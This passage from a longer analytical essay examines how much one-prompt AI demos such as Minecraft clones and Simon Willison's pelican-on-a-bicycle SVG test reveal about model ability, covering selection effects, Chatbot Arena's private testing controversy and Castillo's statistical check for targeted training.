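In *Vibecode Benchmarks*, Senko Rašić records details such as time and cost for four games that he has had many models build: a strategy game, Minesweeper, a flight simulator and a Minecraft-like voxel game. In July 2026, Opus 5 built the voxel game in 50 minutes for $19. In September, Opus 5.5 built it in 48 minutes for $14, with the same harness and effort setting. These are single runs, so the saving may be partly luck.

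Rašić publishes the code and usually names the harness, which makes his collection much more informative than a clip. It also shows that "one-shot" can describe very different processes. Kimi K2.7-code wrote its strategy game in June without any agent software, while most of the later entries come from coding agents that can work on their own for most of an hour. For one small model's Minesweeper, Rašić corrected a few syntax errors by hand. He notes all this beside the entries, but people who are sent only a link to the game won't see the notes.

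The post by tegridydev describes the first output separately from later versions. The 14-word prompt produced a game called Wildblock, which ran smoothly and had saved worlds, seeds, and settings for graphics and controls. One revision then added characters, buildings, lighting, water physics and the beginnings of a community simulation. Two further runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, turned the game into a simulated world seen from above. The whole process took about 145 minutes. A picture of the final version captioned with the original prompt would wrongly suggest that the model made it from that prompt alone.

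The post avoids that by labelling each stage and sharing the code of the first. *ChatGPT-5 Minecraft 3D Clone Prompt* (cedrickchee, 2025) is less precise. It describes a game as the result of "One-shot and a few multi-turn chats", then gives the three most important prompts and leaves out those that fixed bugs. It does at least mention the extra prompts. A reader who sees only a finished game can't tell how many prompts or failed attempts came before it.

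The post by tegridydev also makes a good case for demos. The writer concedes that people have tested models on Minecraft "to death" but still finds it useful, because making many small voxel games has taught them where models struggle and how much revision to expect. By their rough timing, a game of similar quality had taken three to five hours with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one person's judgement, and a laboratory would affect it by preparing its model for Minecraft. But it measures how much help a model needed, which is more useful to know than whether the result looks like Minecraft.

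### Copying, assembling and designing

A model could produce a voxel game by copying an existing program, combining known techniques into a new program, or designing something that did not exist before. Inspecting the code is most informative when it reveals copying. If a long and distinctive passage matches an older program, down to its odd variable names and mistakes, the model almost certainly reproduced it. Finding no match does not rule out copying, because the searcher may have missed the source, or the model may have renamed the variables or translated the code from C into JavaScript. Altering the task is a better way to test whether a model depends on memorised code.

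Small matches with published code are common and prove less. The Texas assignment prohibits copying noise code from the internet, but it includes a one-line random number function with the constants 12.9898, 78.233 and 43758.5453123. The mathematics doesn't require those particular numbers, so a model that used them would almost certainly have learned them from published code, as the students did. Human programmers also routinely build on public work. For example, the developer of *Bevy Meshem*, a library for drawing voxels, thanks the author of the 0fps tutorial.

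Errors in a program can be better evidence of how a model wrote it than matches with existing code. The program on Artificial Analysis' page didn't draw the top of the ground, which a copy of a working game presumably would have done. Its mistakes suggest that the model was putting familiar parts together and connected some of them incorrectly, although it could have copied a broken clone. A flawless program is harder to interpret because either copying or competent assembly could have produced it. As models improve, it will therefore be harder to infer from their code how they wrote it.

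Assembly is a valuable ability. METR's researcher had expected the card games to be far beyond current AI, and estimated needing two to eight weeks to match the simplified versions. The games' source code isn't public, so the model probably had no complete program to copy, though detailed descriptions of the rules were easy to find. But the researcher also warns that rebuilding an existing game depends much more on engineering than on taste, balance or new ideas.

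Any Minecraft clone has a copied design, even if its code is original, because the prompt asks for a copy. 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever* reports on a developer named Holmér, whose game idea other people cloned with generative AI. Someone can take an idea like that without seeing the original code, so a search for matching code would miss the copying.

Design is the hardest of the three to establish by inspection. The reader would need to know that a rule was absent from earlier games and that the model, not the user, thought of it. Wildblock's saved worlds and seeds were not in the prompt, so the model chose to include them, but both are standard in this kind of game. The later community simulation is less standard, but the idea may have come from tegridydev. Hanselman's challenge to leave out the word "Minecraft" would not show who designed the game either, because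 the user would have to supply the design by describing it, and the model would probably recognise the game anyway.

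## Which results get posted

Readers saw Pankaj Kumar's Minecraft clone because Kumar chose to post it and Kobsik then chose to write about it. Other people presumably asked Opus 5 for Minecraft in the same week, got something dull and didn't post it, but nobody counted them. Posted demos are observational data, which come from what people happened to do and not from a controlled experiment. Such data can still be informative, but a viewer needs some idea of what is missing.

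### How many attempts lie behind a post

Best-of-*n* selection means making *n* attempts and showing only the best. One person can do it deliberately, but it also happens when fifty people try a prompt once each and only the pleased ones post. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of coming out well, and no attempt affects another, then all *n* attempts disappoint with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one good result is therefore:

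*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a model makes a striking game in 5% of attempts and 50 people each try once, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of them has a striking game to post. The table compares this model with a much better one, which succeeds half the time.

| Attempts | At least one good result, if 5% succeed | At least one good result, if 50% succeed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
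| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% | 1.08 |
| 200 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 |

A single attempt is 10 times as likely to produce a good clip with the stronger model as with the weaker one. But if the clip was chosen from 50 attempts, it is almost useless for telling the two models apart. The number of good clips would be more useful, since 50 attempts should yield two or three from the weaker model and about 25 from the stronger. To interpret that number, though, viewers would have to know how many people tried each model, and more people try the models that get the most attention.

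Some people who post demos say how many attempts they made. Alex Ermolov, whose snowboarding game appears in Kobsik's article, said that his first run with Opus 5 had no visual glitches. That rules out Ermolov picking the best of ten runs, but people who get good results may still be more likely to post them. If fifty people try once each and one gets a wonderful game, that person can truthfully post it as a first try. Matt Shumer published the prompt and source code for his Call of Duty-style shooter, which is more useful because other people can run the prompt and see what they get.

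The same arithmetic applies to failures. If a model does well 95% of the time, 50 attempts will probably still produce at least one bad result, and people enjoy posting those too. Posted failures are therefore no more representative of what the model can do than posted successes.

### The GPT-5.1 gallery

OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with a gallery of interactive programs that the model had made from fairly short prompts. One was a space game called *EV: Pocket Skirmish*, which looked finished, played well and had bearable sound. One user, who already tested every new model with a very similar prompt, was impressed and tried to reproduce the game with OpenAI's published prompt.

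In several dozen tries, the user never came close to matching the original space game in the gallery. GPT-5.1 reliably produced a copy of the arcade game *Asteroids*, often with one or two glaring faults, very poor sound and a couple of enemy ships that barely worked. In December OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and refilled the gallery with new programs made from the same prompts. The new space game was much simpler than the old one and much closer to the user's own results. The user was certain that the difference was not a fluke, and guessed that it would take at least a thousand runs of the prompt to get anything comparable to the original.

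The number of failures doesn't support that guess. If "several dozen" means 36, a true success rate above about 8% would produce that many straight failures less than 5% of the time. The failures are therefore good evidence against rates above 8%, but weak evidence against lower ones. At a rate of 2%, all 36 tries would fail almost half the time, yet an OpenAI employee who ran the prompt 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one such game. It would take about 3,000 failures to rule out rates above one in a thousand with the same confidence. The user had also spread the tries over several models and settings. If only 12 of them matched what OpenAI had used, the 8% limit would rise to about 22%.

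The user also argued that the gallery game was far outside the range of everything else the prompt produced, which is a better argument than the count. If a runner finishes 36 races within a minute of the same time, we don't expect the next one to be ten minutes faster. But this also makes cherry-picking a less satisfying explanation, because if the model almost never produces such a game, a hundred attempts probably wouldn't include one either. A difference in how OpenAI ran the model would explain the gap more easily.

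There are several innocent possibilities. OpenAI may have used a higher effort setting, which makes a model reason for longer, or a version of the model that differed from the public one. Employees may have competed to make the best game from one prompt, with the winner going into the gallery, which would be a form of selection. Or the model may have had a harness that let it play the game and fix the problems it found. OpenAI used such a harness for a later launch, according to Phaser (2026), the project behind a library for making browser games. GPT-5.4 built a tactical role-playing game over multiple turns, testing it in a browser and using an image generator for the characters. There is no public evidence that OpenAI made the space game in a similar way, but if it did, anyone who sent the same prompt to the bare model would get something plainer, even if OpenAI had discarded no attempts.

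The GPT-5.2 game could be simpler because the first game was an unusually lucky result and the second an ordinary one, or because the first was made with an elaborate harness and the second with a plain one. In either case, the second game would look worse even if the newer model was better. A viewer who compared the two gallery games could easily have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse at making games.

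### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders can't count the attempts behind OpenAI's gallery, but researchers have counted something similar on Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

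*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on several sources of data covering 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few companies tested many unreleased versions of their models under codenames and published only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10. The paper found none from academic laboratories. The abstract of its conference version adds that a provider with 27 private versions made one public, which ranked second.

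Picking the highest score inflates it because each score includes chance error from a limited number of votes, and the top-scoring version has probably had some luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but report incompatible sizes for it, about 100 points from testing 10 versions in their summary and about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text.

They also tried it on the real site, entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is roughly what chance would produce. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A company that could enter both and keep the better score would gain nine places, partly through luck and partly because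 one version may really have been better.

Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study because they were surprised at how rarely one of Cohere's models appeared in contests.

Arena disputed much of the paper. It said any company could test as many versions as the site could handle, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also objected that the researchers had simply picked the amount of variation in their simulation, and that this choice determined the result. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive after release.

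Arena's estimate is plausible. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance typically shifts a model's score by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models should score about 14 points above its true strength. With 1,000 votes, the fewest Arena accepts, it would score about 25 points above. These advantages are small, since a model with a 14-point lead wins 52% of the votes, but scores at the top of a leaderboard are often close.

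In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's operators argue that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between versions. If a company tests ten versions and releases the one that people like best, users get a better model, and helping to find it is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good defence if the company releases the version it tested, but Meta did not do so with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the public version separately.

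The defence doesn't work for demos. When someone makes ten Minecraft clones with one model and posts the best, other people still get the same model, and their own attempts will usually be worse than the one in the clip. Luck also matters much more in a clip, which shows a single attempt, than in an Arena score, where thousands of votes average out most of the chance error.

Private testing can also help a company prepare its models. Each version that a company enters collects requests from visitors, and when Singh and colleagues went from one version to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena conversations in the mixture from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed requests and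 uses an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' output), so the result may not carry over to human votes. Even so, the training improved results on a popular kind of test with little benefit on other tasks.

### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was that Arena permanently publish the score of every version it tests. Arena has not done this. Its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a codenamed model gets a public score only if its maker decides to release it.

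Arena has also addressed what happens after a company chooses a version. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. If a company offers early access on Arena before an official release, it must confirm in writing that the early and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. These rules should remove most of the luck from a published score and prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, but they don't reveal how many versions a company tried.

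Arena also has more at stake than it did as an academic project. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The service's customers include laboratories whose models Arena ranks.

### Other differences between posts

Even if everyone posted their first attempt, their prompts would still differ. Artificial Analysis' *Build a polished, playable browser game* compares models using a very long Minecraft prompt, most of which reads like an encyclopedia article. The prompt includes the price Microsoft paid for the game's developer and the film's box-office ranking. It also describes Minecraft as having no required goals, but its instructions call for a score system, a game-over state and a high-score table. A model that follows these instructions will build an odder game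 than one asked simply for Minecraft, and a viewer who sees only the result may blame the model.

Developers can give a model a system prompt, standing instructions that it receives before the user's request and that the user may not see. Artificial Analysis added one to help the games run in a browser. As recently as April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed a company to choose the system prompt for its own public model, although the current policy no longer mentions this.

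A model's name also doesn't tell readers which harness or effort setting was used. Arena's coding leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without OpenAI's Codex harness, and has separate entries for Opus 5 at two effort settings. A game posted as "by Opus 5" could have come from either setting.

Such differences can affect formal benchmarks too. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. In Reiter's view, OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless. Cuadron could discover the discrepancy because the test had fixed tasks and a score, which one-prompt Minecraft demos lack.

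### Running the same prompt on several models

Users can remove some of these differences by giving several models the same prompt. For example, Kobsik describes how a user, Harshith, asked Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several other models for a 3D Airbus H145 helicopter and compared the results side by side. Another user, atomic.chat, had four models build three physics scenes, including a tornado crossing a field and a wrecking ball hitting an apartment block, and reported that only Opus 5 handled all three convincingly. Three scenes give a slightly broader picture than one. If the user also keeps the harness and the effort setting the same, the main remaining problems are luck and selection.

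Luck matters a lot when each model gets one attempt. Suppose one model makes a good helicopter 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. In 16% of comparisons, the weaker model will succeed while the stronger one fails. If 20 people each run the comparison, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them gets this misleading result. That person may well be the one who posts, since an upset is more interesting than a tie. More attempts per model would help if the user fixed the number in advance and showed every result.

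Arena runs the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, and nobody chooses which results to post. Visitors vote before they learn which models they are comparing, and only these anonymous votes count towards the ranking. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that visitors still see applications with errors, so a broken program can lose a vote instead of disappearing. Arena also limits how many votes it counts from the most frequently repeated prompts, using a filter it strengthened in July 2025. This should reduce the influence of famous demos. On 24 November 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for 3D builds, which are much like the Minecraft clones.

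Blind voting has its own biases. When Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena had enough votes to measure both effects and correct for them. Someone comparing two clips can't do that, and usually knows which model made which.

Even a fair comparison on one prompt ranks the models only on that prompt, and the model that makes the best helicopter may not make the best Minecraft clone, let alone the best online shop. When Arena divided requests for websites and web applications into seven categories, it found that the ranking of leading models could change from one category to the next.

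## Did laboratories train for the pelican on a bicycle?

The pelican is the easiest famous demo to check for targeted training. The prompt is always the same, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", so a sceptic can swap the animal or the vehicle and see whether the drawing gets worse. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, invented the test and runs it on nearly every new model. In *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he said he had counted 30 significant releases in six months. He was finding benchmark scores and leaderboards less and less satisfying and wanted a test whose results he could look at.

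In a 2026 conference talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison said he had chosen this picture because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, pelicans can't ride bicycles, and there was "zero chance" that a laboratory would train a model for something so ridiculous. A few slides later, he described a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle that a senior Google employee had posted, and said that maybe the laboratories had been paying attention after all.

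### The argument that a laboratory would get caught

Almost every time Willison posts a model's drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, someone asks how he knows that laboratories aren't training for it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, answered on 13 November that they would get caught. If a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and if those drawings were notably worse, it would be obvious that the laboratory had trained for the test. He added that even the best models' pelicans were still "laughably awful", so any laboratory training for the test had not done it well.

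He also quoted Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who denied it, saying "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing on a test means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score. The denial covers SVG art in general, not only pelicans, but it is one employee's remark, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since.

Willison's point about awful pelicans was out of date five days later, on 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. In *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*, Willison (2025) called its drawing "genuinely an excellent pelican", and the bicycle's frame was the correct shape. He responded with a harder prompt, which asks for a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, clearly pedalling a bicycle with spokes. In February, another Google model drew the best pelican he had seen, Willison (2026) wrote in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. His argument that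 a lab would get caught if it trained for the test still stood, but it depended on someone checking.

In April 2026, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on Willison's laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, admitted to "a little glint of suspicion", so he used up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle. He again preferred Qwen's drawing, partly because the flamingo wore sunglasses, and concluded that Qwen's developers probably weren't cheating.

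Topfi, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, later got the opposite result from the same two models. Willison had said he was looking forward to a model that drew a great pelican on a bicycle and then a terrible sloth on a skateboard, so Topfi asked both models for the sloth. Qwen's was barely recognisable, and Opus 4.7's was far better. Topfi had seen something similar with Grok 4 Fast, which drew a fairly consistent pelican but a very poor mushroom in a rowboat.

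A flamingo on a unicycle resembles a pelican on a bicycle more closely than a sloth on a skateboard does. Both Qwen results would therefore make sense if its training had included plenty of drawings like the pelican, whether or not anyone had the test in mind. One of the drawings could also have been a fluke, since each check used a single drawing from each model. Catching a laboratory that trained for the test is harder than Willison suggested, because two quick checks of the same model can support opposite conclusions.

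### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

Castillo (2026) ran a much larger check that July in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, a title that plays on "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model to score well on popular tests. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, worded almost exactly like Willison's.

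Castillo ran each prompt three times on each of seven models, four American (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max). He requested the same reasoning effort from all of them. The runs produced 1,008 drawings and cost about $80. He repeated a run only if it produced no valid image, which happened 11 times, so he was not choosing the best of several drawings.

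An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each picture from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings into one score. He reasoned that if a laboratory had trained for the test, its model might draw unusually good pelicans or bicycles, or might do unusually well only when drawing a pelican on a bicycle.

The simple rankings showed none of this. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, ahead of only flamingos and otters, and bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, nearly level with planes. The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations. It might have ranked even lower if Castillo had written "airplane" instead of "plane", because models often drew the animal standing on a flat geometrical plane, which lowered the scores for planes.

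Low ranks are weak evidence against such training, though, because a pelican on a bicycle is hard to draw. A convincing bicycle has pedals, a seat, handlebars, wheels of the same size and a frame that joins them, and the judge found at least one of these missing or disconnected in two thirds of the bicycle drawings. A laboratory could train a model heavily on pelicans and bicycles, and the model's pelican on a bicycle could still score lower than its cat on a skateboard.

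Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical method that splits each score into contributions from several sources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pelicans on bicycles average 3.5 across the seven models, and that one model's drawings generally score 0.2 above average. Its pelicans on bicycles should then score about 3.7. If they score 4.2 instead, the extra 0.5 needs explaining. Perhaps the model's pelicans are 0.1 better than expected on every vehicle, and its bicycles are 0.1 better than expected under every animal. The remaining 0.3 is specific to the combination of pelican and bicycle, so it is the number to check for signs that a laboratory trained on the exact prompt.

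There were 21 tests, covering three such effects for each of seven models. Each p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Effect, compared with the average laboratory | Results across the seven models | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
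| Pelicans, on all vehicles | −0.11 to +0.14 points | Smallest p-value 0.25 |
| Bicycles, under all animals | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Only Gemini below 0.05 (p = 0.022) |
| The pelican on a bicycle, beyond the other two effects | Largest +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | None below 0.05 (GLM-5.2: p = 0.12) |

One of the 21 p-values fell below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce if no laboratory had trained for anything. A standard correction for running 21 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.002, and the p-value for Gemini's bicycles is far above that. It would have narrowly missed significance even if Castillo had named Google in advance, because of the company's known interest in SVGs, and run only its three tests. The threshold would then have been about 0.017.

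GLM-5.2's +0.35 looks most like the result of training on the exact prompt. When Castillo looked through the drawings before the analysis, he thought the model's first pelican might be slightly better than the rest of its work, though he also liked its heron on a skateboard.

### Why the pelicans all face right

All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination faced the same way every time. Some people had cited recurring details such as this, a sun or a scarf as signs that models were reproducing a memorised picture.

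Of all the drawings, 60% faced right, but the share was 78% for pelicans and 81% for bicycles. According to Castillo, models draw pelicans and bicycles from the side because both are hard to draw from the front. A bicycle's chain is on its right side, and photographers like to show it, so models have probably seen far more bicycles facing right.

The rest of the grid gives a rough idea of how surprising it is that all 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right. In the other drawings, about 73% of the pelicans and 78% of the bicycles faced right. If those two tendencies combine in the usual statistical way, a pelican on a bicycle should face right about 87% of the time, and all 21 would do so about 5% of the time. That is slightly unusual, but Castillo had 48 combinations and many details where a coincidence could appear. Pelicans on scooters and antelopes on scooters each faced right in 20 of 21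 drawings. Three drawings by the same model are also likely to resemble one another, which makes a unanimous result less surprising.

The scenery is no stronger evidence that laboratories trained for the prompt. Castillo had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, list whatever it recognised in each picture. It listed a sun in every picture of a flamingo on a boat, a scarf in 38% of those of an otter on a plane, and a basket in 38% of those of a cat on a bicycle. Presumably nobody has trained a model to draw scarves on otters in planes, so a scarf on a pelican doesn't need a special explanation either. Long runs of identical coordinates in the SVG code would be much better evidence of copying, but Castillo's analysis used the finished pictures.

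### What the experiment could have missed

A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance, particularly in a small sample. Castillo warns that his intervals are wide, about ±0.6 points on average. That figure seems to describe the effects for the exact combination of a pelican on a bicycle, which each model drew only three times. The p-values for Gemini's and Grok's bicycles imply much narrower intervals, about ±0.2.

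Suppose a laboratory trained its model until the bicycle under the pelican improved from a rating of 3 to a perfect 5, and nothing else changed. The average of the three ratings would rise by 0.67, and an experiment with intervals of ±0.6 would detect this only a little more than half the time. For GLM-5.2, the p-value implies an interval from about −0.1 to +0.8, so the data are compatible with either no boost or a large one.

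The judge is another weak point. Castillo didn't test whether its ratings matched people's, or whether it would give the same picture the same rating twice. The judge also belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models it rated. Castillo argues that a bias towards one laboratory's style would raise that laboratory's scores across the whole grid, so it wouldn't affect his comparisons between drawings by the same model. This is a good answer to the charge of favouritism, but if the judge rates good and mediocre pelicans about the same, the experiment would have found nothing even if a laboratory had trained for the test.

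The regression also cannot detect training that all seven laboratories did equally, because it measures each laboratory against the average of the seven. If all of them had trained for the pelican on a bicycle to the same degree, their scores would have risen together, and the regression would have estimated the picture to be easier than it is. The main evidence against this is the picture's low ranking, which has the weakness already described. Seven competing companies are unlikely to have trained equally hard for the same joke, but several might have trained for it to some extent, which would make each one's boost look smaller.

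Finally, the choice of models limits the result. Castillo tested cheaper models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, not the flagships used in most launch-day demos. He tested Qwen3.7-Max but not the small Qwen3.6 that drew Topfi's sloth, so his result does not settle that case.

Even with these limits, Castillo's evidence is far better than earlier evidence. In a post about the study, also titled *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026), Willison called it excellent and admitted that his own random spot checks had been far less diligent. He had predicted eight months earlier that a laboratory would get caught.

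### Training on SVGs in general

Some readers of the study objected that a competent laboratory would never train on pelicans alone. It would vary the animals and vehicles at random, much as Castillo did, because a model that practises drawing one picture learns little that is useful elsewhere. Drawings across the whole grid would then improve together, and neither Castillo's regression nor Willison's flamingo would reveal the training.

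Castillo accepts this. He calls such training "SVGmaxxing" and says his data can't distinguish a laboratory that does it from one whose model is just good. He also thinks such training is the more plausible explanation, and says Google does it openly.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and advertised "website-ready, animated SVGs directly from a text prompt" in its announcement. Google DeepMind also promotes the model's ability to turn still SVGs into animated ones on its product page. These statements show that Google considers SVGs a selling point, but they don't describe how it trained the model.

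The most suggestive evidence is the video mentioned in Willison's talk, which came from Jeff Dean, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini. Willison (2026) writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that it shows a pelican riding a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle doing a skateboard trick and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. Three months earlier, Willison had threatened to test any suspiciously good model on "all manner of creatures riding all sorts of transportation devices". Google had more or less run that test itself, and Willison congratulated the team.

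By July, in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) thought Google might have optimised Gemini for any animal on any vehicle, though he still doubted that laboratories were training for his particular prompt. By October he was more definite, and in *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"* he called Google the only laboratory whose staff he knew to have "invested in SVG specifically". He didn't say how he knew, but he follows these companies closely and has no obvious reason to make it up. So Google probably trained for SVGs, though it hasn't quite said so in its announcements.

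The pelican also appeared in an OpenAI video introducing GPT-6 Astra to developers in September 2026, ten months after Willison published McLaughlin's denial. Willison spotted it just before the two-minute mark. The video supports Mehta's premise that laboratories gain from doing well on famous demos, but it doesn't contradict the denial, since a company can show a popular picture without having trained for it.

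If Google did train Gemini on SVGs, the training seems to have taught it how to draw more than animals on vehicles. In November 2025 Tom Gally, inspired by the pelican, had Claude help him write 30 prompts for other unlikely scenes, such as an octopus operating a pipe organ, and ran them on nine models. Willison (2025), in *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark*, compared the drawings of a butterfly inspecting a steam engine and thought Gemini 3 Pro drew the best engine and GLM-4.6 the second best. DeepSeek's engine was a floating brown pill with a hint of a chimney. This is one person's opinion of one prompt, but practice at drawing animals on bicycles would not obviously help a model draw a steam engine.

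GLM, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, shows a similar pattern. After GLM-5.1 drew a very competent pelican in April 2026, someone on Bluesky joked that it must have been trained for the test and suggested a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter. The model produced an animated opossum with the caption "Cruising the commonwealth since dusk", and Willison said the other models he tried didn't come close. This result makes it unlikely that the developers had prepared only for pelicans, though it doesn't rule out training on pictures of animals on vehicles.

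### Do good pelicans still come from good models?

On 16 July 2026, Willison wrote that "for the first year" his joke pelican test had shown "a surprising correlation to how good the models actually were", but that this connection had been "mostly severed". His example was GLM-5.2, which he said drew a clearly better pelican than GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, although he didn't think GLM was in the same class as Fable.

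Willison has not always dated the change the same way. The first year of the test ended in October 2025, but in April 2026 he wrote that the correlation had mostly held until that day, when the small Qwen model beat Opus 4.7. The difference matters little, because he was describing an impression rather than a calculated correlation. He also usually compared one drawing from each model, and his opinion of how good the models were came partly from using them.

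Some early users of Gemini 3.1 Pro also noticed a gap between its drawing and its coding. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* collects their reactions, including one from a user who called the model "king of SVG" but complained that it botched code edits and ignored instructions. Another spent five hours with it and found it worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools at both planning and carrying out the work. The model was strong in other areas. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, and one reader was particularly impressed by its mathematics. But its drawings were a poor guide to how it would handle a long programming job. Willison makes the same point about his test, which doesn't measure whether a model can use tools reliably as a conversation grows longer.

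The correlation could have faded even if nobody had trained for SVGs. In 2024 only fairly capable models could produce a valid drawing with the wheels in the right place, so the test separated strong models from weak ones. Once nearly every model could do that, the remaining differences depended more on style and on how long the model worked. In November 2026, for example, Willison ran Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at two effort settings. At the lower setting it wrote 5,311 tokens and drew a plain pelican on flat green ground. At the higher setting it wrote 31,477 tokens and drew a pelican that rivalled the one from Gemini 4 Neon, a more expensive model. A viewer who thought the two Hydrogen drawings came from different models would probably have judged one model much better than the other.

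Willison still finds the test useful for comparing models from the same developer. Mistral Large 3 drew a pelican he called terrible, and its successor, released in preview in October 2026, drew a good one. Over the same period, Mistral's score on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis rose from 9 to 38. But newer models in a family don't always draw better pelicans. GLM-5.2's pelican was much better than those of the leading American models, but GLM-5.3's lacked its distinctive style, and in November 2026 GLM-5.4 drew a bicycle that didn't look as if it could steer. If Z.ai had been training for the pelican throughout, its newer models should have drawn better ones.

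The prompt has also become a way to identify models, which Willison didn't plan. Claire Vo, who runs an AI service for product managers, found people abusing her free trials to get AI access that they could use or resell, and they often asked for pelicans on bicycles. Willison suspects that they were trying to find out which model was behind the service, since each family of models draws in a recognisable way. He has used pelicans for the same purpose.

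### Which kind of preparation the evidence counts against

Castillo's results are evidence against the narrowest of the three kinds of preparation, training for the exact prompt, or at least any that greatly improved one of the seven models he tested. They provide almost no evidence about broader training on pictures of animals and vehicles, or on SVGs in general, because his grid consists entirely of such pictures. Google probably did some of this broader training. There is therefore little evidence that laboratories drilled their models on pelicans, but Castillo's study doesn't support treating a good pelican as proof of broad ability.

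Castillo did not test Minecraft clones, and his results may not apply to them. A laboratory would gain little beyond publicity by training for one picture of a pelican, but it has commercial reasons to train on games. Models have also had far more public code to learn from for voxel games than for SVGs of cycling pelicans.

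## What happens when a familiar task is changed

Castillo's grid compared a famous prompt with less famous ones, but some of the pictures were easier to draw than others. A cleaner experiment is to take one task and change the parts a model might recognise, while trying to keep the difficulty the same. If the score falls, the model may have been relying on the familiar version. Researchers have mostly done this with arithmetic, school mathematics and bug fixing, which have right answers. No comparable experiment on one-prompt games seems to have been published, so these results apply to Minecraft clones only by analogy.

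### Early experiments

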